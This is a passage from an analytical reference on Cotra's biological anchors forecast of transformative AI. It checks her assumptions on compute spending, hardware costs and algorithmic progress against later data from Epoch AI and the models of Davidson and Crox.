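Epoch's list has no larger run for 2026, but its growth rates allow a rough estimate. Epoch reports that compute among the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, that gives about 10^27. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would use 2.5 × 10^27. Cotra's inputs give about 7 × 10^26 for 2026, because she expected growth to slow sharply after 2025. Her forecast was therefore probably too low for 2026, though it was almost exactly right for 2025.

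### Growth before and after 2025

The change of pace is easiest to see in the yearly multiples.

| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch AI, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4 | 1.3 to 1.4 | 3.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.49 |
| Run length | part of spending | part of spending | 1.4, also part of spending |
| Physical training compute | about 5 | about 1.8 | 5 |

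Alexander uses one growth rate for the whole period. He puts the actual growth in physical compute at 3.6-fold a year, using the Epoch figures that Crox collected. His essay also gives 3.6-fold as the yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected, but that figure includes better algorithms. Removing the 30% yearly algorithmic progress from it leaves expected growth in physical compute of about 2.8-fold, below the 3.6-fold that Alexander reports.

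Epoch currently estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, so 3.6 is too low for that period. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about five. Alexander says that Crox's figures combine past data with projections of what companies plan to do. If those projections assume slower growth, that would explain the lower number. If spending on chips kept growing at its recent pace but training runs stopped getting 1.4 times longer each year, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4).

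The figure of 2.8 also fits Cotra's forecast badly. It is too low for the years to 2025, when she expected about fivefold growth, and too high for every later year. Alexander is right that her spending forecast has been close so far. But she also expected spending growth to slow from 2025, and the data up to the end of 2026 show little sign of that. Her median date of 2052 depends much more on the slow years, because there are 27 of them after 2025.

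### Whether Cotra predicted the data centres

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson "more or less predicted" the giant data-centre buildout. Cotra deserves the praise for her forecast of the size of the largest training run in 2025, particularly compared with what other careful forecasters expected.

In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, the median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of compute. Their later forecasts implied that spending would double every 8.4 years. Some argued that costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, or that recent spending had been partly about status. By 2023, developers had already passed $35 million, according to Epoch's estimates. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the median date moved to about 2090,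 and slower growth in spending was the largest single reason. In 2022, after a fall in technology shares, Cotra also thought a $1 billion run by 2025 was a little less likely than she had in 2020.

But one training run is only part of what a company spends on compute, and a smaller part of what the whole industry spends. Cotra's inputs imply about $1.4 billion for the largest single run of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, the company would spend close to $40 billion in a year.

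Much of the difference goes to work outside the final training run. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, list experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the company never releases. Cotra allowed for such costs by estimating that a whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final run, which would raise her 2026 figure to at most $14 billion. Companies also need chips to run finished models for customers, which her forecast did not cover.

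Most of the buildout takes place outside the leading laboratories, which Epoch AI finds probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch also finds that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Cotra's method could not have produced the spending figure. Alexander says she looked at planned data-centre construction, but the arguments Hadshar quotes from her are about recent spending on training, companies' cash and borrowing power, and the cost of past megaprojects.

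The largest data centre that Epoch knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. If developers got a third of that in practice, as Cotra assumed for the V100, Colossus 2 could complete the training run she forecast for 2025 in about nine days. A nine-month run there would use about 10^28 FLOP, which under her inputs would not have been affordable until around 2031. Developers may not have used the whole site for a single run, but the capacity to do so has arrived well ahead of her forecast.

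### Nostalgebraist's objection

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about machine learning, argued that Cotra's model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's Law would continue. Moore's Law describes how many transistors fit on a chip, but here it means the steady fall in the price of computation. If the price keeps falling for long enough, a developer can afford any of the anchors, including a simulation of evolution, and the biology adds little to the forecast.

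The objection draws its force from the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar. The gains that Cotra could foresee in conventional silicon came to about 144-fold. To reach her ceiling, chips would have to improve by another factor of roughly 60,000, from sources she could only guess at. Nostalgebraist showed what happens to the probability of transformative AI by 2100 when this extra factor shrinks:

| Total improvement in FLOP per dollar | Probability by 2100 |
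|---|---|
| 144 × 60,000, as in the forecast | 78% |
| 144 × 600 | 66% |
| 144 × 6 | 52% |
| None | 34% |

The ceiling makes a similar difference to how much compute a given budget buys. With only the foreseeable 144-fold gain, a $233 billion training run would provide about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, less than the median of even the short-horizon anchor. At the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar, the same money would buy 2 × 10^35 FLOP, enough for the medium-horizon anchor without any algorithmic progress.

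Still, "wrapper" overstates the case. The table covers almost seven orders of magnitude, and the probability changes by about six percentage points with each one. Any model that spreads the training requirement over some 20 orders of magnitude will respond in roughly this way, whether the extra compute comes from cheaper chips, more money or better algorithms. Hardware stands out because Cotra allowed it to improve so much by 2100, but it was a small part of her forecast for the early years. She expected physical compute to grow roughly 4,000-fold by 2025, with a factor of four coming from cheaper chips and the rest from higher spending.

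Alexander replies that the model takes it as a background assumption that Moore's Law will continue, just as it assumes that no meteor will hit the Earth first. Given that assumption, the model is still useful because it calculates when there will be enough compute. The trend only has to last until then, and he thinks AGI is on course to arrive before the trend breaks down.

This answer works for early dates. At the pace Cotra forecast, the foreseeable 144-fold improvement would last until about 2038. Her probability for 2036, the date that mattered most to Open Philanthropy, therefore did not depend on exotic hardware, and neither does the corrected date of 2030.

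It works less well for the forecast Cotra published. By her median date of 2052, FLOP per dollar would have to rise about 7,000-fold, some fifty times the increase she could foresee. Alexander credits her with implicitly predicting that AGI would come before Moore's Law ended, but she reached even odds only by extending the trend well past the improvements she could name. The comparison with a meteor is also too generous, because meteors that end civilisation are extremely rare and the price trend had already slowed in the decade before she wrote. If Moore's Law turns out not to matter, it will be because other inputs grew faster than she expected.

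Alexander is more impressed by a point Nostalgebraist made almost as an aside. The 34% in the bottom row assumes no improvement in hardware, so it depends on Cotra's separate forecast of algorithmic progress. Nostalgebraist pointed out that she had based this forecast mainly on one paper about image classifiers and had, by her own account, spent less time on it than on any other main input. He thought she had spent her time on the wrong things.

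Alexander thinks the aside turned out to be the stronger point, and that Nostalgebraist was "spiritually correct" that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist did find the weakest input, but he did not say that the true rate was faster. He offered the aside as a reason to put less trust in the model's probabilities, including the 34%, and a reader in 2022 could easily have concluded that transformative AI was further away than Cotra thought.

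## Algorithmic progress, the estimate that missed most

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers choose a fixed level of performance and track how much computation it takes to train a model to that level as algorithms improve. They usually report the result as a halving time, while Alexander's essay uses yearly multiples. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly multiple of 2^(12/h):

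- 42 months: 1.22 times a year
- 24 months: 1.41 times a year
- 16 months: 1.68 times a year
- 7.6 months: 3 times a year

Alexander gives Cotra and Davidson's estimate of algorithmic progress as 1.3 times a year and compares it with the 3 times a year that Crox took from Epoch AI. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, the slower rate makes algorithms about 5 times more efficient and the faster one about 730 times, a difference of a factor of 150.

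### What Hernandez and Brown measured

Cotra took her main evidence from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, published two months before her draft. They measured performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. Their fixed level of performance was that of AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 results set off the wave of interest in deep learning. Their copy of AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images.

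They then worked out how much computation 15 later networks needed to match AlexNet, mostly by training open-source versions themselves. Training compute here is the FLOP per image, times the number of images, times the number of passes through the full set. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion FLOP per image, while EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. With about 22 times fewer passes and half the FLOP per image, EfficientNet-B0 needed 44 times less compute. Six of the 16 networks, counting AlexNet, were the most efficient yet when they appeared, and those six fit a steady trend of the required compute halving every 16 months.

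The 44-fold saving depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and the saving would have been 30-fold if its designers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly training adjusts a network, and this often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The halving time is less sensitive than the total, since a 30-fold saving over seven years still means that the compute required halved about every 17 months.

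Hernandez and Brown counted FLOP because the price of a training run depends on more than the algorithm. In a public contest to train an image classifier cheaply, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, partly because cloud computing got cheaper and entrants used the chips more efficiently. Cotra's model already includes such changes in its forecast of FLOP per dollar.

The Astral Codex Ten essay describes this as research on "a task called AlexNet", but AlexNet is a network, and the task was recognising ImageNet photographs. The slip matters because Alexander explains Cotra's error by saying that AlexNet was an easy task. AlexNet's accuracy was the best in the world in 2012, and matching it became easy over the next seven years while the task stayed the same.

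### How Cotra lengthened the halving time

Cotra had studied this input least, and she had not searched the literature systematically. Besides the ImageNet result, she had two pieces of evidence. The first was that solution times for commercial mixed-integer programming software, which solves a family of optimisation problems, halved every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. Hernandez and Brown, who reported this trend, knew of no related field with faster measured progress, and they pointed out that the head of a company selling such software had designed the benchmark and run the analysis. The second was Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields, including chess and Go. Cotra did not examine it closely because most of it predates deep learning, but Paul Christiano thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

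She then chose longer halving times than the ImageNet result suggested. She used 42 months for the lifetime anchor, 36 for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and 24 for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors. Under the medium-horizon anchor, which she favoured, algorithmic efficiency therefore improved by a factor of 1.41 a year. Alexander's figure of 1.3 is close to an average of the yearly rates for all six anchors.

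Her main reason was that large groups of researchers can work directly on a benchmark such as ImageNet. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers couldn't work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one, and any savings would have to carry over from other tasks. She also thought such a model might depend on several partly separate skills, such as vision, language and motor control, each needing its own progress.

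The first reason applies less well to this measurement than it seems to. Researchers after 2012 were competing for the highest final accuracy on ImageNet, and hardly any were trying to reach AlexNet's accuracy with less compute. Hernandez and Brown gave this as one reason to think their figure understated progress. They also credited most of the reduction in compute to techniques that are not specific to images, though they allowed that the same techniques might help much less with some reasoning tasks. If the compute needed for each separate skill halves every 16 months, the total does too, so the argument about separate skills only works if some essential skill lags behind the rest.

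Cotra told readers that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment, and that some would prefer to shorten the halving time instead. Most of the error, however, was already in the ImageNet figure. A 24-month halving time is 0.5 halvings a year, the ImageNet figure is 0.75, and Epoch's 3 times a year is 1.58. Cotra's estimate was therefore 1.08 halvings a year below Epoch's, and the adjustment accounts for 0.25 of that, a little under a quarter. Using Alexander's 1.3 times a year in place of the 24-month halving time raises that share to about 30%.

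She also assumed that by 2100 better algorithms could cut the requirement by at most 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000-fold for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, 10,000-fold for the long-horizon anchor and 100,000-fold for evolution. With a 24-month halving time, a 1,000-fold gain takes about twenty years. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, it takes a little over six, so progress would reach the medium-horizon anchor's limit by late 2026. Anyone who corrects the rate in her model also has to decide what to do about these limits, which Alexander doesn't mention.

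### Epoch's estimate for language models

Cotra's main evidence came from image classifiers, but progress since 2020 has come mostly from language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first large measurement for these models. The researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, gathered published results for language models from 2012 to 2023, tested 25 models themselves, and ended up with the necessary data for 231.

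They did not retrain old and new models to a common level, as Hernandez and Brown had done. They fitted an equation to the results:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and Y is the year of publication, counted from a base year Y₀. Without the two exponential terms, this is an ordinary scaling law, which describes how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The exponential terms allow the loss to fall each year even when model size and the amount of text stay the same. The team then calculated how much extra size and text would have produced the same yearly improvement, and converted that into computation using the formula that training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

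They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Even the slow end is slightly faster than the ImageNet trend and much faster than Cotra assumed. But this interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the form of the equation. The team tried about 90 versions, and the ten that best predicted held-out results gave a combined interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, which includes the ImageNet halving time of 16 months.

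The trend Ho and colleagues found, projected from 2014 to 2023, amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, or almost exactly 3 times a year. Cotra's ceiling for the medium-horizon anchor allowed a 1,000-fold gain over eighty years. Ho and colleagues were careful about the 22,000 figure. Their data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. Researchers also adopted better algorithms at the same time as they moved to larger training runs, so it is hard to tell statistically how much each contributed.

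Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that correcting for this overlap could reduce the estimated gain by about an order of magnitude. This would lower the yearly rate much less than the total. A 2,200-fold gain over the same nine years would still average about 2.4 times a year, a halving time of just under ten months.

The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later improvements such as training models to reason at length before answering. In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated for Epoch AI that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it required more computation for every answer.

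### Gains that appear only at large scale

Like Cotra, Ho and colleagues assumed in their main estimate that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, though they warned that this was probably not quite true. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), using experiments at MIT funded by Open Philanthropy.

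They started with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the measured reduction from all of them together, including the switch to the transformer itself, was 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate reductions.

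The team then trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, the standard networks for language before the transformer's introduction in 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77 times less.

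Algebra explains why the advantage grows. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training compute. Switching to the new design then reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor proportional to C^(1 − p/q). If p and q are equal, this factor is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the factor grows as developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything.

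Dividing computation well between a larger model and more training text also matters more at large scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in computation into model size. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers should increase model size and training text equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The old rule wastes little computation in small training runs, but the waste grows with scale.

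The same inventions can imply slow or fast algorithmic progress, depending on the size of the training run. For a run of about 10^22 FLOP, their benchmark for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold gain from the transformer, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose gains depend on the size of the run, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold, or roughly 1.3-fold a year, which is also the rate Alexander attributes to Cotra.

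These totals rely on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many, so small errors in p and q become large errors in the totals. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale, so better-tuned ones might also narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, or about two years of ordinary progress, and saw no clear slowdown after its arrival. If Gundlach's team is right, progress depends much more on rare breakthroughs than Ho's smooth trend suggests.

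The unexplained difference between the two totals is also larger than the factor of 6.5 that Gundlach's team reported. They treated Ho's 22,000-fold gain as starting in 2012, but it starts in 2014. At one halving every 8.4 months, the eleven years from 2012 would give a gain of about 54,000-fold, 16 times the team's own figure. Better training data and better ways of splitting text into units might explain up to a factor of five, but the team left both out of their total because the estimates were so uncertain.

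### What this means for a 2020 baseline

Cotra estimated how much compute training would take with the algorithms of 2020, when the leading language models were already transformers. The gains from replacing LSTMs with transformers therefore don't lower her estimate, although they make up a large part of algorithmic progress since 2012.

Gundlach and colleagues show that estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the baseline. Their example is a series of ever larger transformers that all share one modern design. The series appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold.

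Their figures allow a rough estimate for the years that matter to Cotra. Without the 352-fold gain from the transformer, the remaining gains of 3.7-fold and 2.6-fold multiply to about 9.6-fold by 2023. If developers adopted all of those improvements after 2020, efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year, and it grew more slowly if they adopted some of them earlier. Adding the full factor of five for data and text-splitting would raise the 2.1-fold rate to about 3.6-fold. So Epoch's rate of 3-fold a year could be right for this period, but the LSTM-era trend is poor evidence for it, and three years that include one large step hardly establish a new trend.

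Algorithmic progress since 2023 is less clear. Gundlach's study ends that year, before much of the recent work on reinforcement learning and reasoning. The study cites a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han whose title attributes most of the progress in pre-training to data.

Compute may affect algorithms in another way, because researchers need it to test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on the assumption that investment in compute leads to better algorithms. Cotra's model treats the two as independent. If they are linked, the rapid growth in compute since 2020 helped produce the rapid algorithmic progress, and a slowdown in one would slow the other.

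The table converts the main estimates to the same units. The last column applies each rate to the six years from 2020 to 2026.

| Estimate | Halving time, months | Yearly multiple | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | 42 | 1.22 | 3 |
| Cotra, short-horizon and genome anchors | 36 | 1.26 | 4 |
| Cotra, the other three anchors | 24 | 1.41 | 8 |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012 to 2019 | 16 | 1.68 | 23 |
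| Language models, from the MIT experiments | 11 | 2.1 | 86 |
| Language models, from Epoch's fitted equation | 8.4 | 2.7 | 380 |
| Epoch's figure in Alexander's essay | 7.6 | 3.0 | 730 |

### Whether hard tasks improve faster than easy ones

Alexander attributes the error to the kind of task Cotra's source measured. He writes that later research found algorithmic progress can be an order of magnitude faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. The source measured progress in matching AlexNet, which was an easy task, so its rate was too low for advancing the frontier of AI. He doesn't say which research he means.

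Schneider-Joseph found support for a similar view in Hernandez and Brown's own paper. He pointed out that they had also reported halving times between 25 days and 6 months, mainly for harder tasks that used transformers. The paper has these results besides the AlexNet one:

| Task | Saving in compute | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
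| English–French translation, compared with a 2014 system | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation, compared with a later system | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

His numbers are right, but only the two translation results involve transformers. Hernandez and Brown marked the Go and Dota results with an asterisk and said they belonged to "a different regime", since each came mostly from one research group over a short time. The Dota figure, a halving time of 25 days, is an especially doubtful measure of algorithmic progress. It would mean a 25,000-fold gain in a year. OpenAI's original program trained for ten months while the game's rules changed about every two weeks, whereas a later rerun that used less compute trained only on the final version.

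The translation results are better evidence, although both end with the arrival of the transformer and so measure progress at the height of one breakthrough. Even on the cautious assumption that translation then made no progress until 2020, the 61-fold saving would be spread over six years instead of three, giving a halving time of about 12 months, still shorter than for AlexNet.

The ResNet-50 result counts against Alexander's explanation. Reaching 92.9% accuracy is much harder than reaching 79.1%, yet the halving time was 17 months, almost the same as AlexNet's 16. Hernandez and Brown had worried that their rate would depend heavily on the accuracy level they chose, and were surprised by how little it did. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later measured progress in image recognition by fitting an equation, much as Ho's team did for language, and got a halving time of nine months. So some of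 the difference between slow and fast estimates comes from how progress is measured.

Other evidence supports Alexander more. In the MIT experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM on the same task rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold when the target became harder. A survey of more than 100 families of ordinary computer algorithms, which Ho and colleagues summarise, likewise found that better algorithms mattered more on larger problems. But these results arise because some new algorithms make better use of large amounts of computation, so their benefit is greatest at the frontier. They have little to do with researchers running out of obvious improvements on easy tasks.

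Hernandez and Brown had also given another reason to expect faster progress at the frontier. Their method measures progress only after a model first reaches a chosen level of performance, so it leaves out the progress that made reaching that level possible. They guessed that scaling up an early game-playing program to match DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used, or more. A measurement that began with AlphaGo would miss that reduction. No model had reached the level of transformative AI, so their method leaves out the kind of progress Cotra wanted to forecast.

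Alexander is therefore right that the AlexNet figure was a poor guide to frontier AI, but the difficulty of the task is only part of the reason.

### What a forecaster could have known in 2020

Cotra could not have looked up the figure of 3 times a year, because nobody had published a systematic estimate for language models when she wrote. Ho's team published one almost four years later, and the nine-month estimate for image recognition dates from 2022.

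Nostalgebraist's complaint that Cotra relied on one paper is fair, but she could have got closer even with that paper, because it contained much of the evidence for a faster rate. Besides reporting the translation results, Hernandez and Brown argued that their ImageNet trend was "likely an underestimate" of progress on the largest training runs. They also suggested improving on it by using scaling laws to estimate how much computation old models would have needed to match new ones. OpenAI researchers had already published such laws for language models.

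Cotra had plausible reasons for expecting slower progress on a transformative model. Weighing them against these arguments for faster progress, she could easily have defended a halving time of about 12 months, with a range of perhaps 4 to 24. That rate gives a 64-fold improvement over six years, compared with 8-fold for her favoured anchor. It would have closed nearly half of the gap with Epoch's figure, measured in halvings per year. To close the rest, she would have had to give two machine translation comparisons more weight than seven years of image recognition data.

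## What the model predicts when its inputs are corrected

Alexander's evidence that better inputs would have fixed the forecast comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and John Crox's 2025 attempt to update that successor, not from Cotra's own spreadsheet. Davidson's model differs from Cotra's in ways that affect the comparison, and Crox changed more than the growth rates.

### What Davidson kept and what he added

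In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson kept the core of Cotra's forecast: the training requirement, the pace of algorithmic progress and the growth of the largest training run.

His target was AGI, which he defined as AI that could do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, with no more than a year's work to fit it into existing workplaces. This is more demanding than Cotra's target, so he assumed it would take ten times as much training compute. He also lowered the probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution used, from 10% to 4%, but otherwise used her distribution. His best guess for the training compute required was 10^36 FLOP.

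One of Davidson's two large changes was to make progress in chip prices and algorithms depend on research spending, using a standard type of growth model from economics. Cotra had extended both trends at rates she chose in advance. In the historical data, each doubling of cumulative research spending went with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for chips and about 1.25 doublings of efficiency for algorithms. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and that research budgets would then grow faster. Even after that point, human researchers alone would double the efficiency of algorithms only every 2.2 years, close to the 1.3-fold yearly rate in Alexander's essay.

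The other change is that AI starts to help with the research before it reaches AGI. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in a research project. People can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, so the project goes at least twice as fast. The AI half could go much faster still, but the human half holds it back. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks would add at most another factor of four. If x is the automated share, his Open Philanthropy summary puts the gain in output between these limits:

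1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64. Davidson worked this out for the economy and applied the same reasoning to research on chips and algorithms.

To connect the gain to training compute, he estimated how much AI could automate at each size of training run. His best guess was that 10^32 effective FLOP would be enough to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and 10^36 enough to automate all of them. At each step, the simulation calculates the size of the largest run and the share of tasks AI can now do, speeds up research accordingly, and uses the faster progress to set the size of the next run. With his best-guess inputs, going from 20% to full automation takes about twelve years if AI doesn't speed up research and about five if it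 does.

### Why the median fell to 2043

Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, which he compared with 2053 for Cotra's model. Alexander's "2053" probably comes from this comparison.

Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to AI's help with research and its effect on economic growth, and about two years to faster growth in spending. Cotra's cap eventually limited spending growth to 3% a year, while Davidson expected spending to keep doubling about every three years until it reached about 1% of world output.

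He followed Cotra in assuming slower algorithmic progress than most measurements showed, so faster algorithms were not among his reasons. He noted that assuming faster progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years. His model therefore repeated the error that Alexander considers decisive.

The training requirement mattered more. When Davidson replaced Cotra's distribution with one whose median was about 10^31 FLOP, close to her short-horizon anchor, the median date moved from 2043 to late 2033. Alexander thinks Cotra's original estimate of the training requirement was about right.

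Crox gives the model's original date as about 2040, probably because of an optional feature that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the finished model more time to think. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson's best-guess inputs give 2044 without this feature and about five years earlier with it. Cotra's personal median was also 2040 by then, but she had reached it separately.

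Alexander says Davidson's feedback loop can't explain why Cotra's forecast was late, because AI had "barely begun" to speed up its own development. His claim was reasonable for the period up to February 2026. By the end of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research, so the loop matters more for the years ahead than for the error in the 2020 forecast.

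### Crox's recalculation

Crox first replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's. He raised the growth in training spending to 2.5-fold a year. For algorithms, he kept Davidson's figure of 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research inputs, but made those inputs grow faster. If they grow 2.4-fold a year, efficiency grows by 2.4^1.25, or about threefold, which matches Epoch's estimate. These changes moved the date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

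He then replaced the training requirement with an estimate based on what existing systems could do:

- He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, and took 2.5% as his central figure.
- He estimated that developers had trained those systems with about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against the algorithms of 2022.
- On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so going from 2.5% takes a little over five.
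- The requirement for full automation is then about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, some 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10^36.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The Astral Codex Ten essay attributes the 2030 date to rerunning Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers, but Epoch's growth rates alone give late 2034. The rest of the change depends on the 2.5%, which is Crox's own judgement and which he admitted was hard to ground in data. Faster growth accounts for about five of the roughly eleven years if applied first, and about three if applied second. Those years reflect higher spending and better chips as well as better algorithms. Crox's work therefore only weakly supports the claim that one wrong parameter explains nearly everything.

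Crox's compute requirement is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's view that the anchors held up, because it is 150 times lower than the median of the medium-horizon anchor, which Alexander finds most plausible. Part of the gap arises because Crox's figure assumes 2022 algorithms and the anchor assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2022, Crox's figure is equivalent to about 2 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is still about 17 times lower than the anchor's median.

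Davidson's post gives a good reason to doubt this way of estimating the requirement. AI has large advantages over people in some tasks, such as those with plenty of training data or easily checked answers, and may automate them long before it can do the rest. Davidson pointed out that people have probably automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that are far from able to automate all of them. The first 2.5% of AI research could be similar, in which case automating it would provide little evidence about what automating the last 50% requires.

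The 2030 date is the average of three scenarios that Crox wrote, using spreadsheets for the yearly growth instead of Davidson's simulation. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026 and the conservative one in 2035. In the aggressive scenario, the systems of 2024 can already automate 10% of AI research and growth never slows. That scenario is almost ruled out, because less than a month of 2026 is left and full automation has not arrived. The average of the other two is about 2031.

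### Two sets of growth rates

Alexander gives growth rates for effective compute of 3.6-fold expected and 10.7-fold actual, while the post by Crox that he links to gives about 2.5-fold and 12-fold. The post seems to be the report card he describes, since it updates Davidson's model with Epoch's data and arrives at 2030. But his table must also draw on another source, possibly newer figures from Epoch or a later table by Crox.

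The difference between 10.7-fold and 12-fold annual growth hardly matters. Both figures include threefold growth from algorithms, so the gap comes from physical compute, which grows 3.6-fold a year in Alexander's table and about fourfold in Crox's calculation. Crox noticed that Epoch's separate estimates of growth in spending and chips, 2.6-fold and 1.35-fold, multiply to only about 3.5-fold, although Epoch had measured 4.6-fold growth in training compute. A table built by multiplying separate estimates could easily be too low for the same reason.

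The difference between 2.5 and 3.6 matters much more. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes until about 2042 at 3.6-fold a year and until 2050 at 2.5-fold. Crox's 2.5 is the starting rate in Davidson's model, when physical compute grows 1.9-fold a year and algorithms improve by about a quarter. Even without help from AI, Davidson expected growth to rise to about fivefold a year once investors recognized AI's potential, then fall to 2.5-fold. The average in his best-guess scenario is a little over threefold, which is closer to Alexander's 3.6.

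Growth of 3.6-fold a year is too high as a long-run rate for Cotra's forecast. Under the medium-horizon anchor, her inputs imply growth of about sevenfold a year until 2025 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, so the average stays above 3.6-fold only until the mid-2030s.

Crox describes actual growth as about five times faster than Davidson assumed, which is the ratio of 12 to 2.5. That ratio overstates the effect on the predicted date. The time needed to reach a given level depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, so 12-fold growth reaches it 2.7 times as fast as 2.5-fold growth. Alexander's two figures imply reaching it 1.9 times as fast.

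### A constant-growth example

Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude allow a simple test of his diagnosis. If effective compute starts at GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grows by a constant factor g each year, it reaches 10^35 after this many years:

12 / log₁₀(g)

At 3.6-fold growth, that is 12 / 0.556, or 21.6 years. The first four rows below use the growth rates from Alexander's essay. The others replace one or both of the corrected rates with estimates from earlier in this reference: Epoch's current fivefold growth in physical compute, and the 2.1-fold algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments.

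| Case | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2042 |
| Correct physical compute only | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 2038 |
| Correct algorithms only | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 2033 |
| Correct both | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 2032 |
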